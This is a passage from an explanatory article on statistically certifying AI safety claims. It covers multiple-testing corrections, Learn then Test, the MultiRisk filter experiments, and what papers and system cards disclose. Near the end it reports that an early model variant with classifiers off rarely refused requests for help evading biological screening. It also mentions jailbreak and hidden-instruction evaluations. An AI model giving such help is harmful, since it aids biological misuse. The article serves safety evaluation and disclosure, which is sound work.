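Finally, they test the chosen model once on fresh data. If it fails and they adjust the weight, the adjusted model is a second candidate. They need to test it on new data or, if they reuse the same prompts, correct for the repeated testing.

### What it costs to try 20 weights

Suppose developers train 20 models and test them all on the same 3,000 prompts. If every model has a true failure rate of 0.1%, each has about a 5% chance of showing no failures. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the chance of at least one error in N independent tests, each with an error rate of δ, as 1 − (1 − δ)^N. For 20 tests at 5%, this is 64%. Developers who report only the best model, with a bound of 3/n, would therefore often overstate its safety.

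The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error among the candidates. With 20 candidates and an overall error of 5%, each may have at most a 0.25% chance of passing wrongly. For a model with failure rate p, the chance of no failures in n trials is about e^(−pn). Setting this equal to 0.0025 gives

p ≈ log(400)/n ≈ 6/n.

The bound for a model with no failures in 3,000 trials therefore rises from 0.1% to 0.2%, and showing a bound of 0.1% takes about 6,000 trials. The correction does not require the tests to be independent, so it holds when all the models answer the same prompts.

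The bound grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so adding more candidates raises it only a little. It is about 7.6/n for 100 candidates and 9.9/n for 1,000. Developers have to count every model whose test results could have influenced the choice, including different seeds and checkpoints. Five weights, with four seeds per weight and ten checkpoints per seed, make 200 candidates and give a bound of 8.3/n.

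Splitting the data gives the same bound for less work. Suppose the developers have 6,000 prompts. If they test all 20 models on every prompt, the bound for a model with no failures is 6/6,000, or 0.1%, and they must judge 120,000 responses reliably. If they use half the prompts to choose a model and the other half to test it, the bound is 3/3,000, also 0.1%. They then judge 63,000 responses, and only the last 3,000 need careful human review, because mistakes during selection cannot invalidate the final test. But if the chosen model fails, they have no other approved model.

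### Learn then Test

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021) turn this kind of correction into a general method in *Learn then Test*. They developed it for settings that developers can change without retraining, such as a filter's threshold, but the argument also applies to a fixed list of separately trained models.

For each setting, the method assumes that the risk is above the limit and computes a p-value, which is an upper bound on the probability of results at least as good as those observed under that assumption. It then uses a procedure such as the Bonferroni correction to select the settings whose p-values are small enough, and returns them. With probability at least 1 − δ, every setting it returns meets the limit. If no setting qualifies, it returns an empty list.

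Developers may then choose any setting on the list, even by comparing performance on the same data, because the guarantee covers the whole list at once. They could release the most helpful approved model without another safety test.

When harms are rare, the number of trials needed depends heavily on the formula used for the p-value. *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022) describes Learn then Test using a p-value from Hoeffding's inequality. If the observed risk q is below the limit α, the p-value after m trials is exp(−2m(α − q)²). With a limit of 0.1% and no failures in 3,000 trials, this gives 0.994, which is no evidence of safety. Reaching 0.05 would take about 1.5 million trials without a failure. Angelopoulos and colleagues recommend a sharper formula, the Hoeffding–Bentkus p-value, which equals (1 − α)^m when there are no failures. It gives 0.05 after 3,000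 trials, in agreement with the 3/n rule.

They also describe fixed-sequence testing, which avoids the correction for multiple candidates. Developers order the settings in advance, test each at the full error rate δ, and stop at the first one that does not pass. They can approve an unsafe setting only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes, and the chance of that is at most δ.

The natural order for testing trade-off weights is from the largest λ to the smallest. Any order chosen in advance is valid, but a poor one can stop the procedure before it reaches the good models, for example if the largest penalty made training unstable and that model fails. To reduce this risk, developers can start at two points in the sequence and test at half the error rate from each, which raises the bound for a model with no failures from 3/n to about 3.7/n.

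They can also use the selection data to choose the order and keep the fresh data for the tests. This improves on testing a single model because they can start with a very safe candidate and move towards more capable ones, still claiming 3/n for each that passes. But the sequence should be short. A model with a true failure rate of 0.01% has a 74% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure, so five such models would all pass only 22% of the time if their results were independent.

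### Several limits at once

*MultiRisk* (Joshi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares Learn then Test with a method for setting several filters that act in sequence. In the experiments, a version of Alpaca-7B answered questions, and three filters checked each answer. Two used scores from Llama Guard 3, a model that detects unsafe content. One of these covered violent crime, indiscriminate weapons and self-harm, and the other covered non-violent crime, defamation and privacy. The third used perplexity, which is high when a model gives its own text a low probability. If any score exceeded its threshold, the system replaced the answer with a short refusal.

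Each filter had a limit on the average unhelpfulness of the refusals it triggered, as scored by a reward model. Within those limits, the aim was to minimise the unhelpfulness of the answers that passed every filter. MultiRisk sets the first threshold as low as its limit allows, then the second given the first, and so on. Lowering a threshold can only increase the refusals from that filter, so the method doesn't need a correction for every combination of thresholds.

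Averaged over ten random splits of the data, each with 500 calibration and 500 test examples, MultiRisk achieved a lower objective cost than three versions of Learn then Test and kept the refusal costs close to their budgets.

The comparison favours MultiRisk in two ways. First, Joshi and colleagues gave Learn then Test smaller budgets to account for a difference between the guarantees. MultiRisk's guarantee concerns the average over possible calibration sets, while Learn then Test limits the chance that the chosen thresholds exceed a budget. The formula for the smaller budgets assumes the maximum loss whenever the Learn then Test guarantee fails. If the MultiRisk budget is 10% of the maximum loss and δ is 5%, Learn then Test gets a budget of only about 5.3%. Second, they used the Bonferroni correction for Learn then Test, although Angelopoulos and colleagues found fixed-sequence testing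 much more powerful.

The experiment also provides little evidence about harm, because its budgets limit refusals, not the share of harmful answers that get through. The objective counts only answers that pass every filter, so extra refusals can never raise it. MultiRisk probably scored lower partly because it refused as often as the budgets allowed. The result is useful for developers who want to limit over-refusal, but someone with a requirement on harmful answers needs a separate test of those answers.

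A second experiment shows the danger of choosing a setting by its observed average. Joshi and colleagues tested a simpler version of MultiRisk that omits the correction for limited data. The simulation had two constraints and used calibration sets of 20 examples. The second constraint had a loss of 90 in 1% of cases, so about 82% of calibration sets would contain no such case. On this constraint, the simpler version had an average loss of 0.67, against a limit of 0.23, while the full method's loss was zero. A developer who picks the weight with the best average on a small test also risks missing rare, large losses.

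### What a reader needs to check a claim

A reader can check a safety claim only if the developers say what they measured and how they chose the model. They should report the cost definition and constraint level, which specify the claim, and the reward range and weight, which together give the general bound on lost safety. They should also report the weight after normalisation, because algorithms such as GRPO can change the influence of each term. They should give the KL divergence per response, since a small figure per token can add up to a large total.

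Readers can use the number of runs to judge how many chances the developers had to find a lucky result. The whole trade-off curve shows what other weights would have given and whether a small change from the chosen weight would cause many more failures. Upper bounds from held-out data allow for chance, unlike an observed average. Results for the worst groups of prompts are necessary because a model can meet a limit on average and still fail often on one kind of request.

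The following entries describe an invented assistant. All the numbers are made up for illustration.

| Item | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Cost | 1 if at least two of three trained reviewers find usable help with serious harm, otherwise 0; prompts drawn at random from users' requests |
| Constraint level | 0.1% of responses, with 95% confidence |
| Reward range | Helpfulness from 0 to 1 |
| Weight before normalisation | λ = 30 |
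| Weight after normalisation | Cost has 18 times the influence of reward in groups with one violation among 16 answers, and none in the 97% of groups without a violation |
| KL divergence | 12 nats per response (0.02 per token) |
| Runs tried | Seven: five weights and two runs that crashed |
| Held-out result | 2 failures in 10,500 responses; upper bound 0.06% |
| Worst prompt group | Medication questions: 2 failures in 600 responses; upper bound 1.6% after correction for 12 groups |

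The invented trade-off curve, measured on 10,000 selection prompts, is:

| λ | Helpfulness | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.84 | 61 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 24 |
| 30 | 0.78 | 3 |
| 100 | 0.70 | 2 |
| 300 | 0.66 | 9 |

The developers decided in advance to discard any model with more than five failures. That left the models trained with λ = 30 and λ = 100, and they chose the more helpful one. The extra failures at λ = 300 suggest that the large penalty made training unstable. Because the final test used fresh prompts and only one model, its upper bound needs no correction for the seven runs.

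The overall claim holds, since 0.06% is below the limit of 0.1%. We can't infer anything useful about rare failures from a KL divergence as large as 12 nats, so the claim depends entirely on the test. However, the observed failure rate on medication questions is 0.33%, more than three times the overall limit, and the data do not exclude a rate of 1.6%. To certify 0.1% separately for all 12 groups, the developers would need about 5,500 trials without a failure in each group, or 66,000 in total. Readers who saw only the overall average would have no reason to ask for these tests.

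### What papers and system cards disclose

Papers differ in which of these items they cover well. Ramirez and colleagues list every weight they tried, with the result of each run and the final value of the multiplier. They measured the results on training data, which is reasonable for comparing optimisation methods but does not support a claim about new inputs. Joshi and colleagues plot performance on held-out data across 101 budget levels for each constraint, with error bands of one standard error, but their budgets are in units of a reward model's score.

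Dai and colleagues' Safe RLHF paper gives its cost limits, its KL coefficient and the results for seven fixed weights, but its most informative safety figure is the share of responses that people judged harmful. Chittepu and colleagues' HC-RLHF paper gives an upper bound on cost, computed from held-out prompts at a stated confidence level, but its cost scale has no natural zero. Girgis and colleagues state most of their limits in units readers can interpret, such as the share of routes that stay on the drivable area. They also show both kinds of normalisation and report the test results that missed the targets.

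System cards, the documents that laboratories publish with new models, give much more space to tests of the finished model than to its training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports separately on challenging prompts, users under 18, jailbreaks in single and multi-turn conversations, and instructions hidden in material that the model reads. This breakdown helps readers find the kinds of prompts that the model handles badly. The section on data and training is about one page long, which leaves little room for trade-off weights, KL divergence or abandoned runs. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November, also has a section on data and training, and much of the card concerns dangerous capabilities and the safeguards against them. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on Anthropic's latest card, Mowshowitz (2026) calls the card's opening part "the usual model training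 summary".

A safety claim can be sound even if the developer does not report the weights. A valid test result does not depend on them, and laboratories have commercial reasons to keep training details private. But if a claim relies on a theorem about training, the weights, reward range and KL divergence are essential. The number of candidates and the history of the test data matter for both kinds of claim, and developers could publish them without revealing much about their methods.

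Some model cards disclose part of the trade-off. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports a high rate of harmless responses to harmful requests and a low rate of refusals on benign ones. Reporting both keeps a model that refuses everything from looking safe. But the two rates give only one point on the trade-off curve, and comparing them with an earlier model's rates does not show how a different weight would have changed this model.

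Reports should also give the sample size behind each percentage. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 95% upper bound on the share Astra did not refuse would be about 12% if the test had 200 requests and about 10% if it had 2,000. Neither figure would be a failure rate for ordinary use, because the test requests are attempts to break the model's safeguards.

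Developers who report a safety result also have to state exactly which system they tested. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products use the same underlying model, but Fable has strong additional safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. A refusal rate measured on one may therefore not apply to the other.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) records how results changed between versions of the model. SecureBio received several configurations before release to test for biological misuse. With the external classifiers off, an early variant rarely refused requests for help in evading biological screening. After SecureBio told OpenAI, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request on that task. All the variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout.

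This record includes a failed candidate that a report on only the released model could omit. The updated variant's perfect score is weaker evidence than the same score on a new task, because OpenAI already knew about the failure and may have fixed only that kind of request. Related requests that the developers had not seen would better test whether the fix works more broadly.
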